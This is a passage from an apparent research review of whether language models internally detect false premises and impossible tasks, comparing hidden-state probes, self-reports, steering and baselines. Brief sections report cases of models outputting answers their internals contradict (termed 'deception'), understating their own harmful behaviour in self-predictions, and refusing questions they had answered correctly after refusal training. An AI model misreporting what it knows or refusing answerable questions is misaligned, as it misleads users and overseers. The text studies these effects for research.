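A short calculation shows how little accuracy this would gain. Assume that the scores for each class form a bell curve of the same width and that both classes are equally common. The best accuracy any threshold can reach for a detector with AUROC A is

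Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. For the logic task, an AUROC of 0.887 gives 80%, very close to the 81% that Villuri and colleagues measured. For Qwen2.5 7B's premise check, an AUROC of 0.64 gives only 60%. The same model's difference-of-means direction, at 0.77, gives 70%. Moving the threshold would therefore take the premise check from roughly 50% to 60% and leave it 10 points behind.

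The results on CREPE look more like those on the shorter ant paths than those on the logic task. On the shorter ant paths, the margin was slightly better than chance and the probe was moderately better than the margin. Villuri and colleagues think the model had partly worked out the ant's position. A model may likewise have partly recognised a false premise, without all of that information reaching its yes-or-no answer. Unlike the ant task, however, CREPE does not rule out clues in the wording, so the probe's extra success on CREPE could still come from how people phrase confused questions.

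Villuri and colleagues took the hidden state and the margin from the same prompt, so their comparison shows what information was lost between the two. Wagner, however, took the hidden state while the model was preparing to answer the question, and the premise check from a separate prompt. Wagner's results don't show whether a probe on the premise-check prompt would score 0.77 or 0.65. If it scored 0.65, the model would have lost no information between that hidden state and its reply, and the problem would be how the prompt led it to process the question.

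### A trained probe against an untrained prompt

The probe was trained on labelled questions, which the premise check did not have, so part of the probe's lead on CREPE may come from those labels rather than from access to hidden states.

Evidence from error detection suggests that labels can matter a great deal. For *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), researchers compared several ways to detect wrong answers by Qwen2.5 3B on 200 problems:

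| Method | Uses labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | Yes | 0.953 |
| Agreement among five answers | No | 0.823 |
| P(True) | No | 0.721 |
| Search for a truth direction in hidden states | No | 0.718 |
| Stated confidence | No | 0.674 |

The search for a truth direction used the same hidden states as the probe but no labels, and it did no better than asking the model. Access to hidden states alone was therefore not enough to produce the probe's large lead. But the probe needed very few labels, scoring 0.956 after training on only 20 problems. Those 20 examples would fit in a prompt, so researchers could easily give the model the same help.

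The probes that Choo and colleagues trained were well ahead of even a prompt with four labelled examples, but their lead varied with the label. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 18.5 percentage points for whether a request needs outside information and only 1.2 for whether it changes something. The prompt for the second label included an explicit rule to go by the verbs in the request. This suggests that a model can match a probe when the instructions state the annotators' convention precisely, although one label is weak evidence. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt and probe had unequal access to the model, and that the gap might not hold with other prompts or further training.

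An equal test on false premises would give the model worked examples from the probe's training questions. It would try several wordings of the premise check and choose among them using separate questions, as Wagner did to choose the probe's layer. It would also include a version of the model fine-tuned on the same labels to report false premises. If the fine-tuned model matched the probe, asking would have been shown to work as well as probing. This would not show that the original model already recognised the false premises, because fine-tuning can teach a model new things as well as improve its reporting.

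Nobody appears to have run this whole test on false-premise questions. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of wording. Besides the prompt with worked examples, they tried several procedures that make the model check a question's assumptions before it answers. With nine variants of three such procedures, Qwen2.5 7B fully corrected between 18% and 22% of CREPE's false premises, about the same as with no check. Google's Gemma 4 E4B corrected between 25% and 30% in the variants they report. Rewording the check therefore seems unlikely to help small models much. However, these figures describe only the printed replies, which might not reveal a change in the ranking if the threshold remained poorly set.

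The closest equal test with fine-tuning is older and concerns true and false answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers from two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). Probes were more accurate in all six combinations of model and dataset, but their lead ranged from less than 1 percentage point on BoolQ to more than 20 for GPT-J on CREAK.

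After fine-tuning on correct question-and-answer pairs, GPT2-XL beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. The models are far weaker than current ones, and the result covers only factual claims, but it shows that a probe's lead over prompting can disappear when the model receives comparable training.

Liu and colleagues also examined the individual disagreements between probe and output. They sorted them into three main kinds:

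- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure.
- In what earlier authors had called deception, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the word but do not claim that the model intends anything.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's output on others.

If models routinely recognised the truth and withheld it, the second kind should be common. It appeared in significant numbers only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In most other cases at least one of the two methods was uncertain, and the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. On SciQ, combining both methods raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, compared with 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the output, so the output contained information the probe had missed.

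A misplaced threshold may explain the CREAK result. GPT-J's direct answers were 50.4% accurate on CREAK, almost exactly chance, which is what a model that always gives the same answer would score on balanced data. Liu and colleagues do not report an AUROC that would settle this, though they suspect that a better prompt would have changed the result.

### What hidden states add to a strong output baseline

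For someone building a detector, the relevant measure is how much hidden states improve on everything else that is available. A probe can beat each output signal separately and still add nothing to all of them together. The added-value test measures the improvement directly. It trains one classifier on all the output signals, trains another on the same signals plus the hidden state, and subtracts:

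gain = AUROC(output signals + hidden state) − AUROC(output signals)

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) ran this test with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the models had to recall the identifier of a cybersecurity technique or weakness, and a reply counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The output baseline combined the answer chosen, its length and format, its full text, token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the text of the prompt. Because it includes the prompt, the baseline also covers much of what a probe could learn from a question's wording.

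| Task | Model | Output baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier recall | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifier recall | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

On identifier recall, a probe with an AUROC above 0.9 added almost nothing, because the baseline was already close to perfect. Li and colleagues tried to extract more information from Qwen's hidden states by rewriting each identifier as a separate statement about whether it exists. This raised the probe's own score from 0.944 to 0.978, but adding the probe to the baseline still improved the result by only 0.004.

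The hidden states helped more on multiple choice, where there was more room for improvement. But the baseline in the table used only the text of the chosen option, and Llama often explained its choices. When Li and colleagues added the full replies to the baseline, the gain from Llama's hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is 0.026 to 0.052, so the hidden states still added information, but the drop shows that a weak baseline can exaggerate a probe's value.

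Other studies have also found small gains from probing. Kirin reports that once a baseline includes question difficulty, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning add little to predictions across different questions. Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions and found that ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. Combining the two brought no improvement. Most of the failures were fragments, which are easy to recognize by reading the text.

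CREPE still lacks an added-value test, and Wagner did not combine the three self-reports into one detector. A rough estimate of what that would achieve is possible. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and their errors are independent, the best combination of detectors with AUROCs A₁, A₂ and A₃ has an AUROC of

Φ(√[Φ⁻¹(A₁)² + Φ⁻¹(A₂)² + Φ⁻¹(A₃)²])

For Gemma 2 2B, with scores of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.54, the formula gives 0.72, which is above its logistic probe (0.70) and just below its difference-of-means direction (0.74). For the other four models it gives 0.64 to 0.70, below both kinds of probe. These estimates are probably too high, because a model's self-reports are likely to be wrong on some of the same questions. Combining the self-reports might therefore remove much of the probe's lead for Gemma, but it would probably leave a clear lead for the difference-of-means direction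 in the Qwen models. It is unknown whether that lead would remain if the baseline also included a strong text classifier.

### When the output does not show what a probe can read

The clearest evidence against the view that outputs contain most of the information comes from a study of arithmetic, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026). The researchers gave models problems that take two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. The model then had to continue from the error, much as a model answering a false-premise question continues from a false claim. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them with and without extended reasoning.

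Probes distinguished prompts containing an error from prompts without one, with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. They also scored above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from their training data, so they had learned more than how to recognize particular kinds of mistake. The best token-probability measure scored only 0.57 to 0.69. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their replies. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models used only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Pandey and colleagues found similarly uninformative confidence scores in Apple's model.

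These results don't rule out a misplaced threshold. The token-probability measures describe how confidently the model writes its answer, and the confidence score also concerns that answer. Neither measures the margin on a direct question about whether an earlier step contains an error, which Villuri and colleagues' results suggest could be much more informative.

The probes also could not predict whether the injected error would make the final answer wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This estimate is imprecise because the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems without an injected error, and the error could spoil only those answers. If the estimate is right, one reason confidence in the answer failed to reveal the error is that whether the context contained a mistake was nearly unrelated to whether the answer would be wrong.

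### How far to trust a model's description of itself

P(IK) depends on the model having some knowledge of itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this knowledge by asking models to predict their own behaviour, using nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, including recent frontier models. In one evaluation, a model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from the user, for each school subject. They compared the predictions with the measured rates, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

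When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. This rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But when asked about "capable AI agents in general" with the same questions, their answers predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect a general idea of how AI systems behave, with little specific to each model. Frontier models did not do detectably better than smaller ones.

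Asking the models about themselves did consistently lower their estimates on evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points compared with their estimates for AI agents in general.

A P(IK) score could be generic in the same way, reflecting how hard a question looks for any AI system. Kadavath and colleagues raised this possibility about their trained version. Many false-premise questions look easy, so they could still get a high score. Researchers could test whether the score is generic by also asking the model whether a capable AI system could answer the question, then comparing the two scores. The finding matters less for the premise check, which needs no self-knowledge.

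Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. Fine-tuning a model to report P(IK) could have the same problem. Fine-tuning it to check premises would not, because training does not change whether a premise such as "China joined the EU" is true.

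Even a self-report that reflects something inside the model may not reflect the model's state before the question. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) had eight models with 1B to 27B parameters rate themselves from 0 to 9 on qualities such as happiness and focus during ten-turn conversations, and compared the ratings with probes for the same qualities. Among the cases with a significant positive association, the probe's reading before the rating question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for the reading taken as the model began its reply.

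The question itself had moved the hidden state about 3 standard deviations along the probe's direction, compared with its position when the conversation continued without the question. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply moved it just as far. Martorell and Bianchi studied emotional language rather than factual premises, but the same difficulty affects Wagner's comparison. A premise check adds an instruction, and the model's reply depends on the hidden state after that instruction. The model could therefore do poorly on the premise check even if the signal is strong while it answers normally. Probing the same questions under both the normal prompt and the premise check would show whether the signal is still there when the model has to report it.

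## Whether the signal tracks falsity or unfamiliarity

A probe that beats every text classifier, so that wording and genre can't explain its score, may still detect something other than a false premise. The hidden state might reflect that the premise is false, that the question names something unfamiliar, or that the model is not recalling any stored fact. These often occur together. For example, all three are true when a question asks for the capital of an invented country, so a probe for any one of them would flag it.

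Telling them apart requires questions that have some of these properties and lack others:

| Question | False premise | Unfamiliar subject | No stored fact to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which Chicago hospital was Barack Obama born? | Yes | No | No |
| Which school did the mayor of a tiny village attend? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What did Barack Obama eat for lunch on his tenth birthday? | No | No | Yes |

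Obama was born in Honolulu but later lived in Chicago, so a model has plenty of facts linking him to Chicago. A probe for falsity should flag only the question that assumes he was born there. A probe for unfamiliar subjects should flag only the question about the mayor, and a probe for missing recall should flag the questions about the mayor and the lunch. Only the falsity probe would detect false premises, because the other two would raise false alarms and miss the error about Obama's birthplace.

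### Features for known and unknown names

Models represent whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which express a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction acts as a feature that is active or inactive on a given token.

The researchers had Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each feature's score for detecting unknown names was

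s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

They ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and kept the top one, so that it had to work for all four. In Gemma 2 2B, this feature is active on "Turquoise Submarine" but not "Yellow Submarine", and on "20 Angry Men" but not "12 Angry Men". It is also active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", even though a question about him may contain no false premise.

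These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also refused a question about where LeBron James was born. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it caused the model to produce a birth date for a made-up player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

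Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the heads that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name. An unfamiliar name can therefore suppress recall, which helps explain why falsity and unfamiliarity are hard to separate.

When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the same features shifted its answer only a little.

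A feature like this would probably flag "When did the Beatles record Turquoise Submarine?" But it should miss "When did the Beatles record Paint It Black?", because the band and the song are both famous. That premise is false because the Rolling Stones recorded the song.

### Recall can look the same for right and wrong answers

A wrong answer can also come from recalling something real. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model uses the same association that would correctly complete a sentence about where he studied.

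They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 incomplete factual sentences. To find out whether a wrong answer relied on the model's associations with the subject, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

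The table shows how well three detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Detector | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

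Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, regardless of whether the answer is true. Familiarity also seems to matter, because a subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probe does. Popularity is useless for detecting associated errors, but the probe still has a weak signal there, so hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond how famous the subject is.

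Part of this contrast comes from the sorting method. It classes errors as associated when the subject's name strongly influences them, so they resemble recall by construction. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results, but they found the same similarity when they altered the name's hidden states.

Training the model to refuse had the same weakness. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new associated errors.

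### Why familiar subjects are the hard case

Associated errors occur mostly with well-known subjects. In Cheang and colleagues' least-viewed group, 1% of all answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors.

A false premise about a familiar subject creates a similar problem. The question about the Chicago hospital contains two well-known names that really are closely connected, so the model can recall facts about them just as it would if the premise were true. To detect the error, it has to compare the claim in the question with the fact that Obama was born in Honolulu.

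This may also explain why answer confidence worked on Wagner's invented countries but not on CREPE. Answer probability showed a similar split in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, at 0.86 for Llama's unassociated errors and 0.49 for its associated ones.

CREPE's questions about saunas, steam and power plants contain few unfamiliar names, so unfamiliarity probably explains little of the probes' success on them. It is harder to rule out that the probes detect when the model has no answer to recall. A model may know a lot about power plants but have no stored explanation of how they store current, because power plants don't store current. A probe that detected the missing explanation would do better than chance on such questions without detecting that their premises are false.

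In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tried to separate failed recall from other reasons for getting a question wrong. The test set has 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff. Qwen3 1.7B got about two-thirds of these 153 wrong but refused none. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The refusals apparently depended more on the date than on whether the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

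On the obscure questions, a probe predicting whether Qwen's answer would be right was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best text baseline. But for Llama 3.2 3B, similar probes beat the text baselines by 21 to 25 points on two other datasets, and they kept most of that advantage when transferred between datasets. How well probes can detect successful recall therefore seems to vary greatly between models. Wagner's difference-of-means directions, by contrast, score about equally well on CREPE in all five models, which is weak evidence that they detect something other than recall.

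### Invented countries and little-known ones

Wagner's test with invented countries can't separate the three explanations, because all three apply to its questions. However, the probe trained on those questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware, where the unanswerable questions are mostly about familiar ideas and many of the answerable ones are trivia about particular people and places. A probe that had learned only to spot unfamiliar names should do no better than chance there. The probe may instead be detecting missing recall, since a model has no stored answer to either an open philosophical question or a question about the capital of an invented country.

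Wagner also ran a test with real countries and three relations: capitals, official languages and currencies. Each group had three items. One linked a country to the correct answer, one linked the same country to a wrong answer of the right type, and one concerned a little-known country that the model was unlikely to know about. These are the AUROC scores for detecting the little-known country:

| Relation | Model | Hidden state | Output uncertainty |
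|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Languages | Gemma 2 2B | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Currencies | Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Languages | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The hidden states clearly contain information that this output measure lacks, but it concerns unknown subjects, not false premises. The Comoros, one of Wagner's examples, is a real country with a capital, so a false-premise detector should not flag a question about its capital. (Nauru, another example, has no official capital, but the labels don't depend on that.) Prominence alone doesn't seem to explain the result, because the hidden states still scored 0.96 in 30 groups of capitals matched for population, where a measure of prominence did no better than chance.

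The wrong answers in each group are closer to what a false-premise detector should find, because they change the claim but keep the same country. Wagner tried to sort items into true, false and unknown by combining the signal for unknown countries with a separate signal for truth. On capitals and languages in Gemma, this method gave a verdict for 51 groups and made an error in one. But the truth signal was unreliable on currencies, and Wagner chose capitals and languages after seeing that. Gemma's hidden states may therefore hold separate signals for "unknown" and "false", at least for simple facts about countries.

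### A design that separates ignorance from silence

A model that answers a false-premise question may lack the fact that contradicts the premise, or it may have the fact and not mention it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for factual errors in general in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They found that errors made despite having the knowledge were common across models and datasets, and that different models made errors on different questions. They therefore recommend building a separate dataset for each model. CREPE uses the same labels for all models, and these record whether a premise is false but not whether a particular model knows that.

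The missing information could be collected in four steps:

1. Write each question's premise as a separate statement, such as "Power plants store current." CREPE's annotators have already done this for the false premises.
2. Ask the model several times whether the statement is true, and several times whether its negation is true. Using both versions guards against a habit of saying yes.
3. Keep the false-premise questions whose premise the model always rejects and the sound questions whose premise it always accepts.
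4. Score the model's replies, the premise check and the probe on these questions. Then score the probe on false premises that the model accepted, using the same sound questions for comparison.

If the model still answers the false-premise questions kept in step 3 without objecting, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. The probe's two scores would also help show what it detects:

| What the probe detects | False premises the model rejects | False premises the model accepts |
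|---|---|---|
| Falsity that the model can recognise | High score | Near chance |
| Unfamiliar names or missing recall | Lower score | Higher score |
| Wording | Similar score | Similar score |

The middle row assumes that a model can reliably reject a claim only if it has some stored knowledge about the subject.

The existing CREPE scores already set a condition that this design could test. Suppose the model rejects a share k of the false premises, and the probe scores a on those questions and 0.5 on the rest. With the same sound questions in both comparisons, the overall AUROC is

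k·a + (1 − k)·0.5

The difference-of-means direction for Qwen2.5 7B scores 0.77. For the model's knowledge that premises are false to explain the whole score, the model would have to reject at least 54% of CREPE's false premises when asked about them separately (k ≥ 0.54), even if the direction were perfect on those it rejects (a = 1). Nobody appears to have measured this share.

### Experiments that come close

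Several experiments have used part of this design, but none has compared a false-premise probe's scores on rejected and accepted premises. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of Llama 2 direct factual questions and kept only the facts each model got right. They then changed one detail of each fact and asked a question that assumed the change, such as why Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1920 (the correct year is 1921).

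On facts about films, the 13B model scored 100% on the direct questions, as the selection guaranteed, but averaged 24.3% on the 4,004 false-premise versions. Its score depended heavily on phrasing, ranging from 52.1% on one question template to 0.8% on another. The smaller 7B model averaged 46.5%.

These figures may understate how often the models detected a problem. A reply counted as correct only if it named the true detail, so "Einstein did not win the 1920 prize" would fail because it doesn't mention 1921. The direct questions also tested whether the model could supply the right detail, not whether it would reject the false one.

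To find out what went wrong, Yuan and colleagues replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX" and recorded the output of every attention head. They then ran the original question again, giving one head at a time its output from the placeholder version and holding the others fixed. A few heads, mostly in the early layers, strongly affected whether the model could retrieve the true detail. In the examples they examined, these heads attended mainly to nearby tokens and did not capture the link between the false detail and the subject.

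Switching off 15 of these heads at the false detail raised the 13B model's score on films from 24.3% to 59.0%. Switching off five raised the 7B model's score from 46.5% to 77.7%, while switching off random heads had almost no effect. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the false detail disrupts retrieval of the stored fact. If so, the model has stored the fact that would expose the error but does not retrieve it, and so does not recognise the error. However, the method requires the location of the false detail as an input, and it may work partly by hiding that detail from the rest of the model.

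In a later study, *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) came closer to asking about the premise itself. They asked three models whether a German political party supported a policy and whether it opposed that policy, repeating each question three times. They then asked questions that assumed the wrong position, such as whether voters had discovered that a party wanted to abolish the euro.

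GPT-4o rejected the false premise in all three replies for 52.7% of the questions where it had answered all six direct questions correctly. It accepted the premise in all three replies for 85.4% of those where it had answered none or only one correctly. Knowledge therefore made a large difference, but often wasn't enough for GPT-4o to reject the premise consistently. Its direct answers were right 89.5% of the time when the correct answer was yes but only 63.6% when it was no, which is why step 2 needs both versions of each statement.

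Because Lachenmaier and colleagues did not analyse questions with true premises, a model that challenged everything would have looked perfect. They also counted "I don't know" as a rejection, so 52.7% is a generous estimate of how often GPT-4o corrected an error it could recognise.

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) looked for the true fact inside Minerva 7B, an Italian model. Their small test used 25 facts and five ways of introducing a falsehood. Minerva got 18 wrong when the question took the falsehood for granted, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", but only one to four when the prompt stated the falsehood and asked for the truth. These prompts differ in what they ask as well as in how they introduce the falsehood.

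In all 18 cases, Davide and Collovà found the true name among the top ten tokens they read from the model's later layers. This doesn't show that Minerva had detected the error, since the words "capital of France" could bring up "Paris" in any context. In the 25 errors where the true name was readable, removing the direction for the false name from the hidden states corrected 11, while removing a random direction corrected none. This fits Yuan and colleagues' view that the false detail interferes with recall. Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe to detect the truth. It was 77% accurate on new prompts, but removing its direction corrected none of the errors.

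## Whether the signal reaches the answer

Davide and Collovà's experiment suggests that a model may not use everything a probe can read. Whether a signal affects the reply depends on what the later layers do with it.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Suppose the later layers reduce a hidden state h to a single margin,

m = u·h

and the model challenges the question whenever m is above zero. Real layers are not linear, so u only approximates their effect near a given state. A probe scores the same state along its own direction d. Pushing h a distance α along d changes the margin by

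α(u·d) / ‖d‖

If u and d are at right angles, the change is zero, and the model ignores the signal however well the probe reads it.

For example, suppose that false-premise questions have the hidden state (3, −2), sound ones have (1, −2), and the probe reads the first entry.

| | Margin, false premise | Margin, sound question |
|---|---|---|
| u = (0, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| u = (0.5, 1) | −0.5 | −1.5 |
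| u = (0.5, 1), after a push of 2 along the probe's direction | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| u = (0.5, 1), after a push of 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The probe perfectly separates false-premise questions from the others in every row. In the first row, the signal does not affect the model's answer. In the second, the signal raises the margin for false premises, but not enough for the model to challenge them. A push as large as the natural gap between the two kinds of question makes the model challenge only the false premise, while a much larger push makes it challenge every premise.

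Steering can therefore show that a direction is connected to the reply, but not that the signal affects replies at its normal strength. When Lavi and colleagues steered models towards abstention, the result looked like the last row of the table. A more informative experiment would use pushes close in size to the natural gap, compare them with pushes in random directions, and count how often the model challenges sound questions.

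### Impossible maths and code

Du and Hu studied the link between signal and reply using tasks with no valid result. They made 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of code prompts, each with one possible and one impossible version of the same operation. The impossible versions include dividing by zero and adding a number to a piece of text in Python. Prompt length did not distinguish the two versions (AUROC 0.498).

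Du and Hu's difference-of-means direction separated possible from impossible prompts with an average AUROC of 0.939 (range 0.841 to 0.993) across 11 models with 1.7B to 70B parameters. Without first removing the main variation among answerable prompts, the direction still scored 0.907, so this step helped only moderately. The removed part, which Du and Hu attribute mostly to topic and format, scored 0.890 on its own. Surface differences between the prompts may therefore contribute to the signal, and Du and Hu report no word-count baseline that would measure them.

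Results by task type, from an earlier set of eight models, show the same pattern. The direction scored at least 0.997 on even roots of negative numbers, where a minus sign reveals the problem. It scored 0.55 to 0.96 on matrices with no inverse, which a model can identify only by calculating, and 0.67 to 0.87 on undefined trigonometric values. The paper's opening example of a model answering an impossible question, cot(−540°), is one of these trigonometric values, so the signal is only moderate for the kind of question the paper uses to illustrate its claim.

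### Recognition and refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research found that a single direction largely controls this behaviour. Du and Hu computed this direction for each model as the average hidden state of 50 harmful requests minus that of 50 harmless ones. Its cosine similarity with the impossibility direction averaged 0.087, so the two are almost at right angles. They conclude that models represent the impossibility but the refusal mechanism does not use it, which they call a routing failure.

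This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good reply to an impossible calculation says that the value is undefined or that the code raises an error, rather than refusing to answer. In the four models examined most closely, none of the replies to impossible prompts was a plain refusal such as "I cannot answer". A signal unrelated to refusing harmful requests could still lead the model to say "undefined".

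In a second, more direct test, Du and Hu used only impossible prompts. They took the average hidden state for prompts where the model acknowledged the problem and subtracted the average for prompts it answered anyway. The resulting behaviour direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction, ranging from 0.16 to 0.59 over six combinations of model and dataset. The true alignment may be closer, because each behaviour direction came from about 50 prompts and sampling noise tends to pull cosines towards zero.

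The signal therefore seems to be partly connected to the right kind of reply. Consistent with this, the models acknowledged the problem on 31% to 58% of the impossible prompts, depending on the model and dataset.

Instruction tuning does not seem to have created the separation between the impossibility and refusal directions. In six models without this training, the impossibility direction averaged an AUROC of 0.977 on maths, and its angle to the refusal direction was similar to that in instruction-tuned models.

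### Steering on impossible tasks

Du and Hu steered four models. They added the direction on possible prompts, to see whether the model would start calling them invalid, and subtracted it on impossible prompts whose problem the model had acknowledged, to see whether it would start answering. The table shows the percentage of replies that switched, minus the percentage that switched with a random direction, at the steering strength that worked best.

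| Model | Maths, added | Maths, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Ten of these 16 effects are between 33 and 52 points, which is good evidence that the direction can influence whether a model treats a task as valid. On questions about passages, adding the direction had an effect of only 4 to 24 points. The effect of subtracting it could not be measured on these questions because the models almost never said that the answer was missing.

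The pushes were much larger than the natural signal. Du and Hu used strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 standard deviations of the prompts' scores along the direction. If the scores in each class form a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.939 puts the two averages about √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.939), or 2.2, standard deviations apart. Even the weakest push was therefore more than twice the natural gap, and it was repeated for every token the model wrote. On code prompts, adding the direction to Mistral had an effect of 2 points at the two lowest strengths and reached 35 points only at the highest. Strong pushes also often turned the output into repetitive nonsense, which counted as a failure to switch.

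Neither test covers adding the direction when a model would otherwise answer an impossible prompt, which is the case that matters most in practice. A cruder experiment tested this with 16 models. At the best strength, invented answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points on maths, 9 on code and 0.4 on passages. If the only problem were that a clear signal failed to reach the answer, strengthening the signal should have helped more, although the damage caused by adding the direction too strongly may have hidden some of the benefit.

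The size of the effects also depends on how the replies are scored. Language models helped label them, and the first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. An earlier, keyword-based scoring of the same outputs gave peak effects of 42 to 100 points. The later, stricter scoring rejected replies that gave an ordinary answer and then added an irrelevant warning.

### From impossible tasks to false premises

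Du and Hu also tested whether the direction learned from impossible maths prompts could detect false premises in FalseQA. Without retraining, it scored an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.90 across the eight models of the earlier set, so the result depends heavily on the model. Shared vocabulary can't explain the higher scores, because the direction came from prompts about square roots and matrices, while the FalseQA questions were about things like fish walking on the street. But, like any detector tested on FalseQA, the direction may be detecting absurdity rather than factual errors.

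They did not steer any model on FalseQA, and their warning against grouping impossible tasks together with false premises applies to the routing explanation. Arithmetic is enough to settle whether a number can be divided by zero, but a model needs a stored fact to recognise that power plants don't store current. Evidence that models fail to act on impossible tasks therefore can't establish that they have recognised false premises.

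### False claims inside a task

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, using 300 requests that each contain a false claim. One asks for the main features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. The researchers presented each request first alone and then inside a larger task, with details such as who the user was, the output format and what to leave out. A language model judged whether each reply corrected the claim.

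| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected in every task version | Fully accepted in one combined task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 4.0% |

The three other models, Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Qwen3.5, fell from 96–99% to 51–80%.

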